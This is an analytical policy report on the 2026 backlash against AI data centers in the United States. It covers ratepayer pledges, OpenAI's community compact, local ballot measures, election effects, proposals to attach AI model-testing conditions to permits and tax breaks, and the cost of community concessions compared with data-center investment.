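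The proclamation, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Federal Register, 2026), presents these commitments as a guarantee that data centers won't increase household electricity costs. But it describes the rate negotiations as voluntary and sets no penalty for failure. Households have no formal role in the arrangement, and Power Magazine found no independent audits and no defined method for deciding whether a company had paid enough. Trump suggested that faster permits, rather than regulation, would make the pledge work. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told him at the signing that the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President" (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*).

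A household couldn't check the guarantee from its own bill, because bills also rise for other reasons. A study for the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade group, attributed California's largest increases to wildfire spending. Testing the guarantee would require estimating what bills would have been without the data centers, as PJM's market monitor does for capacity.

The promise to bring new generation also leaves out timing. If a company opens a data center in 2027 and the power plant it paid for opens in 2031, it has kept its promise, but other customers may have paid higher capacity prices for four years. Anthropic, which didn't sign, had promised in February to cover the price increases its demand causes until new supply arrives, although it acknowledged that it was still working out what to do about the data centers it leases.

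Most of the evidence of performance comes from the companies and predates the pledge. Indiana regulators had approved an agreement with Amazon that is projected to save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years. Google claims savings of more than $1 billion in Arkansas, and Meta claims $650 million in Louisiana. These figures are mostly forecasts, so they don't show that customers have saved that much. Utilities were also adopting special tariffs for large customers without the pledge, and regulators had approved 36 of them by November 2025.

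PJM's July auction attracted very little new generation. This is a poor result if the pledge was supposed to bring a rush of construction, but four months was too short for a fair test because most plants take years to build.

xAI promised at the signing to develop 1.2 GW as its supercomputer's main power source. That matches the size of the gas plant it was already planning in Southaven. The company can keep its promise to ratepayers by building the plant that its neighbors are fighting in court.

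### OpenAI's compact

In November, OpenAI announced the National Community Compact, which sets out what the company will do at its own sites, and a policy blueprint that proposes laws for the whole industry.

In the compact, OpenAI promises to pay for all the electricity its campuses use and the infrastructure they require. It will also provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers don't have to pay if it cancels a project, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. It had already promised in January and March that its data centers wouldn't raise local electricity prices.

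The larger change concerns non-disclosure agreements, which may prevent officials who sign them from telling residents which company wants to build or how much water it needs. OpenAI says it will largely stop asking for these agreements. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026) lists exceptions for security, trade secrets, proprietary information and competitively sensitive details. The last exception could be broad, because an AI company might not want rivals to know how much computing power it is building.

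OpenAI also promises to consult residents while plans can still change and to write a local compact for each site. In Effingham County, Georgia, residents helped shape a $4.8 million grant for free school meals, or about $340 for each of the county's 14,000 pupils. OpenAI and its partner SB Energy committed $6 million to child care in Pike County, Ohio.

For ratepayers, the most useful part of the Georgia project may be its contract with Georgia Power, which lets the utility cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high. Utilities build for peak demand, so a customer whose supply can be cut at those times costs everyone less. Because this right is in the contract, the utility doesn't have to rely on a general pledge.

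The compact's main weakness is that it covers future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, while OpenAI still rents much of its computing power. Oracle is a partner in OpenAI's projects in Saline, Michigan, and Port Washington, Wisconsin. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026) reports that residents near Saline have complained about the local grid and water supply, but the compact may do nothing for them.

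Adopting the policy blueprint could fix this by turning some of the promises into law. It recommends that states make all large customers pay the extra costs they cause, and that governments restrict non-disclosure agreements. A state could then enforce the same terms against OpenAI's landlords and competitors.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company had worked on the announcement for months and planned it before the election results, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*. The earlier deals in Georgia and Ohio support his account. But OpenAI published its promises on November 5, so the November 3 votes can't have been a response to them.

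### Opposition after the first pledges

In April, a month after OpenAI and Oracle signed the White House pledge, opponents of the two companies' 1.3 GW campus in Port Washington won a measure that requires voter approval for certain tax incentives on large projects. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives the result as 2,710 to 1,371. The campus was already under construction, and opponents had earlier failed to recall the mayor, Ted Neitzke, according to Bisnow.

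The vote didn't stop the campus, and the pledge hadn't dealt with tax incentives. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that business groups sued the city over the measure, and that a judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result might not stand.

Voters continued to oust officials over data centers after the White House pledge. In Festus, Missouri, they removed the council members who had approved a $6 billion data center. Officials in Warrenton and Cascade Locks had lost their seats in similar disputes before any of these pledges.

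Some opponents wanted a statewide moratorium. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. In Ohio, campaigners proposed a constitutional ban on data centers that need more than 25 MW and had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures. The Ohio measures that Ballotpedia reported in November were all local.

### The 41 local measures

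Bonatesta (2026) counted the November 3 ballot measures for Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. The table groups the measures by what they would do.

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as one on large data centers | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
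| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Zoning for unincorporated areas | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory vote in favor | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
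| Rezoning for a data center | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission to build, or terms for negotiating | 2 | Boulder City, Nevada; Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
| Review requirement for some developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Other counts differ slightly. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports nearly 40 measures. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot*, reports more than 40. Both report ten states and a single exception, in North Dakota. The radio station WOWO counted 18 Ohio communities, which would match Ballotpedia's 21 Ohio measures if Wilmington's four measures count as one.

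Summaries of the votes sometimes overstate their effects. Mahoney writes that every measure outside Harwood banned construction or halted planned projects, but nine of the 40 were advisory and some others only added conditions. Harwood's voters rejected an extra review that would also have applied to other kinds of development, but they didn't approve a data center.

Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data center development, according to Mahoney, the same share as in Upper Sandusky. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted no when asked whether the council should approve data centers for AI. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports opposition of 83% in Chouteau Township and at least 74% in three other Illinois townships.

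None of the 41 measures was in Virginia or Texas, two of the most important states for the buildout. Developers can also look for land outside a town's limits. The votes closed a few dozen places to large projects, which matters more to a developer with a site there than to the industry's total capacity.

### Ottawa bans large data centers

Ottawa, Kansas, agreed in December 2024 to sell land in an industrial park to Lightfield Energy, which proposed a 300-acre data center. In May 2026 residents formed a group called Ottawa United and petitioned for an ordinance against large data centers. The city commission did not act on it, so two residents sued. In October a judge ruled that the ordinance had to go to a vote.

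The project had failed by then. City staff reported in September that Lightfield still hadn't submitted the required agreements, and the commission voted to end the sale. Ottawa United kept campaigning because there could be "another company" interested in the site, member Kim Conard said. On November 3, about 72% of voters approved a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to KSHB television reporter O’Shea Becker.

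The coalition therefore stayed together after the project was stopped. It had also held together across party lines, as Conard is a Democrat and Jessica Christopher, who wrote the ordinance, is a Republican.

Some of Ottawa United's members might accept a data center on better terms. Conard said the town needed "guardrails", and other residents had complained that they didn't know enough about the likely effects. OpenAI's promises to publish plans and consult people early are aimed at such complaints. But neither OpenAI's pledge nor the White House pledge binds Lightfield, and a town negotiating with a developer that has no announced tenant can't know whether either will ever apply.

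Christopher suggested that several towns could each host 25 MW. This would share the burden more fairly, but matching xAI's 1.2 GW plant would take 48 towns. Serving chatbot users from scattered sites is easier than training a frontier model across them, so a 25 MW limit would mainly keep out the largest AI campuses.

### What the votes show about the pledges

None of the measures was about the pledges, and many voters may never have heard of them, so the results don't show that voters rejected the companies' offer. Voters could also choose only yes or no. Someone who would accept a data center with strict conditions might still vote for a ban if the alternative was no new rule at all.

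The places that voted weren't a random sample. Citizens initiated more than half of the measures, so those towns already had enough organized opponents to run a petition. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so the town didn't vote. Court rulings also kept some strong campaigns off the ballot. Opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, had 21,029 valid signatures and needed 15,611, but the state's Supreme Court blocked their referendum. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives.

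Even so, the towns that voted may not have been very unusual. In the ABC News Voter Poll, about three-quarters of House voters nationwide opposed new data centers in their communities, close to the 77% in the local measures. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a person can oppose new data centers without wanting to ban them.

The pledges applied nationwide, so there is also no comparison group, and comparing opposition before and after March doesn't settle much. Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but barely rose in the second, which could be an effect of the White House pledge. But Relae's count of cancellations for the third quarter was well above the previous year's, so any calming effect was probably short-lived.

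A survey could test the pledges more directly by describing them to a random half of respondents and then asking everyone whether they would accept a nearby data center. Researchers could also compare towns where the site's user is unknown with towns where a signatory has announced that it will use the site. The next local votes come too soon to show much about OpenAI's compact. Clarksville, Arkansas, has two measures in December and Mandan, North Dakota, has one.

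### Governors and legislatures

Data centers were already an issue in the 2025 elections. Abigail Spanberger made their energy demand part of her successful campaign for governor of Virginia, and the issue also came up in New Jersey's race for governor and Georgia's elections for utility regulators, according to Goldman's *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win in Virginia, New Jersey* (2025).

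The clearest case in 2026 was Texas, where Gina Hinojosa became the first Democrat to win the governorship in more than three decades. She had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centers, stricter rules on water and power, and an end to tax breaks. Democrats also won in Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. The Business Times reports that the Democratic victories could expose half of the proposed AI data center additions in the United States to stricter scrutiny. Cleanview estimates that new governors could pause 41% of capacity.

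These figures describe what governors might be able to affect. Not all the winners want a moratorium. Josh Shapiro's administration offered NorthPoint faster permits in Hazle before he tied tax breaks to local support. Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed Maine's moratorium.

It is also hard to say how much data centers contributed to the victories. In one national poll, more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote. But Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats, according to Bonatesta, and a national swing that large would have helped their candidates for governor regardless of the candidates' views on data centers.

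Lehane said OpenAI had spent months discussing its ideas with candidates, including challengers, and that some of its projects might be delayed. The company may have time to make its case in Texas, because Hinojosa would need Republican votes to turn her moratorium into law. Democrats won the state House, but Republicans kept the Senate.

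## Proposals to tie AI safety conditions to data-center approvals

The offers and pledges to neighbors and ratepayers provide money, cheaper power or quieter buildings, but they don't limit the AI models a company trains. Opponents could ask for such limits instead. For example, a county might approve a data center only if outside experts can test the models for dangerous abilities. The US government briefly planned something similar for data centers on federal land, and a bill in Congress would stop construction nationwide until AI products need federal approval.

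### The executive order of January 2025

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build frontier AI data centers on federal land. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), would require companies to pay all the costs, bring enough new clean power, and accept conditions on the AI itself.

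| Subject | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow "technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security", including for model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds |
| Evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the government's AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on any model that a company develops, changes, runs or stores at the site |
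| Repeated review | Work with the government on "regularly recurring assessments" of how models from the site could affect national security |
| Investors | Report who finances the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments object to on security grounds |

The purpose of the evaluations was "assessing the national-security or other significant risks of those models". But the evaluation clause set no consequence for a model that did badly, so a company could apparently have helped with the tests, learned that its model was dangerous and still released it.

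The government could set these conditions because it was the landlord. A company that disliked them could build on private land instead, so the government couldn't impose conditions that cost the company more than the federal site was worth to it.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. This was about three weeks after the departments were due to announce the winning companies and months before the target date for starting construction, so nobody saw how the conditions would work at a running data center. In the replacement order, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for qualifying projects, such as loans, grants and tax incentives.

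### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a national moratorium bill in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June. Under the Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, construction and upgrades of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would also have to stop. Loudoun County's pause, by contrast, covers only applications.

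The bill applies to any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it leaves undefined. It also applies to sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or that cool their hardware with liquid.

Companies could keep training models on the chips they already have, and better methods would let them get more out of those chips. The bill would therefore slow the growth of computing power without stopping AI development. How much it would slow development depends partly on whether replacing old chips with faster ones counts as "upgrading", which the bill doesn't define either.

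The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release and check, among other things, that they don't threaten "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centers couldn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and affected communities could reject them.

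Requiring federal approval is a much stronger safety condition than Biden's, because the government could refuse. But the requirement applies only to products before their release, so a company might still train a dangerous model and use it internally without seeking approval.

Congress could also lift the moratorium at any time by passing an ordinary law, whether or not the conditions had been met. Companies whose data centers were blocked would have a strong reason to accept regulation they now resist, but an equally strong reason to lobby for repeal without it.

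The bill went to committee in both chambers and had seen no further action by late August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). All 15 House sponsors were Democrats. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea by March and that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called it "idiocy".

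The midterms gave its supporters new hope. On November 17, House Democrats, including two who had just won their seats, held a press conference to urge its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026). But the bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 they would normally need to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill. It is therefore very unlikely to become law while he is president.

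### State tax breaks and Pennsylvania's standards

States and towns seem to have written few if any conditions about model safety into their data center rules in 2026. In February, Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) counted at least 27 bills in 14 states that would end tax breaks for data centers or make them harder to get. The stricter terms concerned energy, water and construction practices, and some states have also considered wage requirements. The local agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared mostly deal with money, water and noise.

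Even campaigners tend to treat model safety separately. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) has a section for states on protecting people from AI harms, separate from its proposals on energy and labor standards. It also recommends that the federal government attach public-benefit conditions to all investment in AI, and these could in principle include testing.

A state could add an AI safety condition in the way Pennsylvania sets other conditions for data-center developers. Governor Shapiro's GRID standards require developers who want state support to pay for new electricity infrastructure, consult local communities, hire local workers and meet stricter environmental rules. Under his August order, developers that don't meet the standards must pay sales tax on their computer equipment, IBTimes UK reports.

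The state can attach terms to a tax break more freely than a town can attach them to a permit, because no company has a right to the tax break. The exemption also matters to whoever buys the servers, which may be the AI company rather than the developer. In February, Pennsylvania's revenue department estimated that the exemption could cost the state nearly $1.9 billion over seven years, although the department can't track the losses directly.

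Suppose a company buys $5 billion of equipment in Pennsylvania, and an exemption from the 6% tax saves it $300 million. If the exemption also required outside testing of every model the company trained there, at a hypothetical cost of $20 million, the company would probably agree. But if the exemption let the state block a model that the company expected to earn $1 billion from, the company would save money by paying the tax. A state can therefore use an exemption to get access and information from AI companies, but probably not to seriously limit what the companies release.

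This approach also conflicts with the common demand to end the tax breaks. A Democratic bill to repeal Pennsylvania's exemption passed the state House and stalled in the Senate. Repeal would bring in revenue but leave the state without a benefit to attach its standards to. The Sanders bill, which would forbid subsidies for new data centers, would have the same effect.

### What a zoning board can demand

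A town that wanted to impose safety conditions would probably start with its zoning board. Many boards can issue conditional use permits and revoke them if the developer breaks the terms. The AI Now Institute recommends that towns create a separate conditional use permit process for data centers.

State law gives zoning boards authority to regulate land use. A board can limit a data center's noise because the noise affects the neighbors, but the board would struggle to justify a rule that a model mustn't help people make biological weapons, since that danger would be the same wherever the data center stood. A developer could sue over such a rule and would probably win.

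The US Constitution also limits permit conditions. In cases from 1987 and 1994, the Supreme Court held that if a permit requires a landowner to give up property, the condition must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A testing requirement takes no land, so this rule might not apply, but state courts generally also expect zoning conditions to relate to the use of the land.

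Some officials believe the law doesn't let them refuse a data center. About 1,100 people attended the vote on the Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah, according to Waging Nonviolence (2026). The commissioners approved it, and some said they had no legal choice. In June the county passed a six-month moratorium, too late to affect Stratos.

A town could instead ask the developer to promise model testing in a community benefits agreement, since a company can agree to things a board couldn't impose. But the town needs something to offer in return. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the developers sued the township of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. A township in that position has little chance of gaining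 a say over OpenAI's models.

Congress could also bar state and local governments from setting such conditions. In 2025 the House passed a provision that would have blocked state and local rules on AI, including those on frontier risks and data centers, according to the Center for American Progress Action, but the Senate removed it. In March 2026 the White House again called on Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, though the new Democratic majorities make that less likely.

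### Finding the right company and checking what it does

The company that applies for approval often doesn't train any models. In Hazle, NorthPoint is the developer and Amazon Web Services is the intended user, and Amazon rents computing power to other companies. A promise from NorthPoint about model safety would have little effect unless it bound everyone who later used the servers.

Biden's order only partly solved this problem. It let one company own a data center and another operate it, and the evaluation clause covered both. But the clause bound only companies under contract with the Defense or Energy department. An AI laboratory that rented servers from one of these companies would have had no such contract. That company would have had to put the testing requirement into the lease, and some laboratories would presumably have rented elsewhere.

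Even if the promise binds the right company, a town would find it hard to check. The town can measure noise at the fence and read the water meter. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing the data center does, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. To learn that, an inspector needs the company's records and enough expertise to understand them.

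Two bills that Warner introduced in July 2026 show how much more a national government could do and what would still be difficult. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes both. One would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. A board of technical experts would determine which models were dangerous enough to be covered. The other bill would deny a tax break to many AI data centers without green-building certification. It counts a site as an AI data center if at least 20% of it is used for AI, but it doesn't specify how to measure that share.

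Warner's testing rule would apply to a model wherever the company trained it, so it wouldn't depend on a building permit. It is also fairly mild. The agency could recommend fixes but couldn't block a release, and the minimum fine for refusing access would be $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

A town could accept proof that a federal agency had tested the company's models instead of doing its own inspections. In June 2026, the White House set up voluntary cybersecurity testing, with access to models up to 30 days before release. A local condition based on this testing would be easy to check. It would change nothing for companies that already take part, but it could discourage them from dropping out.

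### Moving the work elsewhere

A company could accept a testing condition at one site and train its most advanced models at another. The order's wording made this harder because it covered models "run" at a federal site as well as those developed there. A company that trained a model in Texas and served it to customers from federal land would still have had to cooperate with an evaluation, but it could have avoided this by serving the model from a private data center instead.

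Companies may also be able to avoid state and local conditions by building on federal land. Trump and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum have promoted data centers on public land, partly to bypass local opposition, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), an article sympathetic to the Democrats. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or backed bills to ban such projects.

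Companies couldn't avoid a nationwide rule by moving to another state, but they could still build abroad. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. The Sanders bill tries to limit building abroad by banning exports of chips and computers for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws today, so American companies would find it much harder to expand overseas. But the ban wouldn't stop China from using its own chips, and critics mainly worry that China would catch up while American companies waited.

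### The case for using the leverage

The best argument for safety conditions is that AI companies now need something from the public. A company can release a model without asking anyone in Pennsylvania, but to build a gigawatt data center there it needs permits, power and usually a tax break. Large data centers are also hard to hide, and opposition to them crosses party lines. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, counts conservative farmers and suburban homeowners as part of the kind of coalition the left has long hoped for.

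The companies might also accept the cost of independent testing, which could be less for an AI company than the $101 million ERCOR offered Olyphant. Every other state would benefit as well. If tests required by Pennsylvania revealed a serious flaw in a model, the company would probably fix it for all its users, because it generally sells the same model everywhere. A testing requirement might therefore be worthwhile even if only one large state adopted it.

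Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think AI companies can withstand losing many local fights, since opponents do best against speculative projects at an early stage, while well-funded ones tend to survive. If that is right, one town's refusal does a company little harm, so the town can't get much in exchange for its approval. A state that controls a valuable exemption or permits for many sites has a stronger bargaining position.

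Schneier and Sanders also argue that the focus on data centers distracts people from the companies' growing economic and political power. They would rather have states regulate how companies use AI and tax the computing it needs. They add that demand for large data centers may fall as the smaller models that run on people's own computers and phones improve. This shift seems more likely to affect everyday use of AI than the training of frontier models, which still requires very large sites.

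### Whether opponents would make the trade

Someone would have to persuade local groups to demand model testing, and to accept a data center if that demand were met. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the opposition as a series of distinct fights over about 1,500 planned data centers in 49 states. Nobody can negotiate for all the groups.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the opposition as a "proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself". The University of Virginia experiment, in which people judged data centers by their opinion of the whole AI industry, supports this. Such people might care more about model safety than about a compensation payment. But if they think AI companies are dangerous, they may not trust a safety test that leads to approval of the company's data center.

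The trade is worse for people whose main complaint is about the site, because they would live with the noise while everyone in the country shared the benefit of safer models. A Hazle resident who refused $10,000 because it wouldn't cover her house's lost value would get even less from a model evaluation.

Many organized groups are also blocking data centers without making a deal. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) credits an Indiana group and local residents with stopping at least a dozen proposals, and a North Carolina network and its partners with at least 17 local moratoriums. Groups that can block a site have little reason to approve it in return for conditions that someone else would have to enforce.

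The Sanders bill avoids the problem by combining everyone's demands, so people worried about electricity bills and people worried about human extinction can support the same moratorium. That unity might not survive negotiations in Congress. At the November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy costs, grid strain, and air and water pollution. Prominent Democrats had campaigned on restricting construction or making operators pay more of the costs, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026).

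Senate Republicans have already advanced a bill on electricity costs that would require state regulators to consider rules for sharing the costs of large data centers, but not to adopt any. A stronger version that protected household bills and let communities refuse a data center would give many of the moratorium's supporters most of what they want. Federal approval of AI models would probably be among the first demands dropped, because AI companies would fight it hard and few local groups depend on it.

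## What the concessions cost next to the investment

The sums developers and AI companies have offered look large in a township of a few thousand people but are very small next to what the biggest companies spend on data centers.

### Spending in 2026 and the cost of a gigawatt

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts of 2026 capital expenditure that the four largest builders gave investors in October. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The total is $720 billion to $740 billion, though some of it pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's chief executive expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

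From July to September, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. NorthPoint's whole $165 million package for Hazle would cover less than two hours of that spending.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, with roughly two-thirds going to chips and other IT equipment and the rest to real estate and power infrastructure. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and other overheads. The $41 billion estimate may therefore be too high for a site whose developer quotes its total power.

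### The concessions on one scale

The table compares each main offer with the cost of its project, where the developer has announced that cost or the site's capacity allows an estimate. The last column compares every sum with the cost of a $41 billion campus.

| Case | Total | Payment schedule | Project cost | Share of project cost | Share of $41 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | $20 million | One-off sums at milestones | $6 billion (announced) | 0.3% | 0.05% |
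| Delhi Township (refused) | $20 million | – | Over $10 billion (announced) | Under 0.2% | 0.05% |
| xAI's water plant in Memphis | $80 million | One-off | – | – | 0.2% |
| Authors' settlement with Anthropic | $1.5 billion | One-off, in installments | – | – | 3.7% |
| Hazle Township | $165 million | $60 million one-off, $105 million over 15 years | – | – | 0.4% |
| Olyphant | $101 million | About $26 million at milestones, $75 million over 15 years | About $28 billion (estimate for 672 MW) | 0.4% | 0.25% |
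| De Soto | $20 million | Yearly for 10 years | – | – | 0.05% |
| Loudoun County's data center taxes | About $1.1 billion a year | Yearly, no end date | – | – | 2.7% a year |
| Maine power line | $258 million | Mostly over 40 years | $1.5 billion (final) | 17% | 0.6% |

The totals overstate the long-term offers because money due in 15 years is worth less than money today. At a 6% interest rate, Olyphant's 15 payments of $5 million are worth about $49 million now.

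Announced project costs can also understate the investment. Lighthouse's announced cost of $10 billion for up to 1 GW in Delhi Township is only a quarter of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, so it probably excludes the tenant's chips. With the chips included, the offer would be nearer 0.05% of the cost.

The Hazle package would be at least 1% of the project's cost only if the campus cost $16.5 billion or less. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $16.5 billion would buy about 400 MW, or 27 MW for each of the 15 buildings. ERCOR plans 96 MW per building in Olyphant, so the Hazle package is probably well below 1% of the project's cost.

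The Maine utility offered concessions worth a far larger share of its project's cost and still lost the referendum, though the rate relief came to only a few dollars a year per customer.

Ordinary taxes can bring a community much more than these voluntary payments. In the earlier example, Loudoun's equipment tax raised $62 million over five years on servers that cost $1 billion, about 6% of their price. A county that waives such a tax in exchange for a benefits agreement could easily lose money.

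Amazon paid George Washington University $427 million for a campus in Ashburn, in Loudoun County, and planned four data center buildings there. In October 2026, after widespread opposition, it agreed never to build data centers on the land. It also promised the county 25 acres and $5 million, together worth about $70 million, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of a Washington Post report. Amazon can still use most of the site for housing and other development, but it had paid roughly four times the assessed value because it expected to build data centers.

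### An extra 2 cents per kilowatt-hour

Suppose regulators charged data centers an extra 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to protect other customers. A 1 GW site running at full power all year would pay

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.02 ≈ $175 million

The annual charge is 0.4% of the campus's $41 billion capital cost. Over 12 years, at a 6% interest rate, the charge would be worth about $1.5 billion today, or 3.6% of the capital cost.

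Real sites don't run at full power all the time. Epoch AI assumes that servers use 71% of their capacity on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14%, which would reduce the charge to about $142 million a year for a site with 1 GW of servers. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running such a site costs $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of the equipment spread over its life, so the charge would add less than 2%. It would raise the site's electricity bill by about a quarter, from a base price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

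Some actual charges are similar in size. Virginia's new electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the full-power site $96 million a year. PJM's proposed ceiling of $555 per MW-day for emergency capacity comes to about $203 million a year for 1 GW, or 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large AI company could therefore afford the new power plants it needs, but it would still have to wait for someone to build them.

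A $10 increase in monthly energy bills would halve support for a nearby data center, according to a Politico poll cited by the Uptime Institute. The $175 million would give nearly 1.5 million households a $10 monthly credit for a year. Settling ratepayers' complaints about cost therefore looks affordable, provided that regulators pass the money on to households.

### What a month's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the costs and revenues of a 100 MW AI data center in the United States over 12 years. At full capacity, the data center would initially earn nearly $200 million a month from its chips. At that rate, a 1 GW site would earn about $2 billion a month.

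A month's delay costs the owner less than a month's revenue because the owner also buys the chips later and much of the revenue is postponed rather than lost. In the model, a three-month delay reduces the value of the 100 MW site by $178 million, or $59 million a month, and a one-year delay reduces it by $543 million, or $45 million a month. According to the paper, the analysis is similar for a 1 GW site because most costs grow with capacity, so a month's delay there would cost roughly $450 million to $590 million.

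By this estimate, Olyphant's $101 million equals the cost of eight to ten days of delay at a 672 MW site. A builder who owned the chips should pay the borough that much if it would reliably save a month.

But an offer rarely guarantees approval. The most a builder should pay in advance is

increase in the chance of approval × months saved × cost per month

Suppose a refusal would delay a 1 GW project by a year, at a cost of $5.4 billion. If an offer raised the chance of approval from 50% to 60%, the builder could rationally pay up to $540 million, or 1.3% of the capital cost. The 50% starting point is realistic, since Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. In a township with Hazle's 4,500 households, $540 million would be $120,000 per household. If the offer raised the chance by only one percentage point, the limit would be $12,000 per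 household, close to what NorthPoint offered. A company that pays only after approval, as NorthPoint would, could offer more because it owes nothing if the project is refused.

Companies may be offering little because they doubt money will change many decisions, or because they have other sites ready. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and his colleagues that companies usually pursue permits at several sites at once and that getting power is the bigger bottleneck. If a site can't get power for two years, a six-month zoning dispute may cost its owner almost nothing.

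The model's figures are also uncertain. They are based on the assumptions that each GB200 chip system initially rents for $10 an hour and that customers use 70% of the capacity. If rental prices fell, delay would cost less. But the model leaves out the cost of falling behind competitors, which could make a delay of a few months much more expensive for a company training a frontier model.

### Who can afford larger offers

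A developer that provides only the building and power has less to spend on concessions than the company that owns the chips. If it charged rent of $150 per kilowatt a month, it would collect $150 million a month from a 1 GW site, compared with the $2 billion its tenant could earn from the chips. It also invests less, so the same concessions are a larger percentage of its investment. Olyphant's $101 million would be about 1.1% of the cost of the real estate and power alone.

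Delay can still ruin such a developer. Some leases let tenants cancel if the site opens late, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. A developer at risk of losing its only tenant might pay more to stay on schedule than it would lose in rent from a delay, if it could borrow the money. Many developers have little experience of such borrowing. The Week's *Data centers* reports that almost half of the US pipeline belongs to first-time developers.

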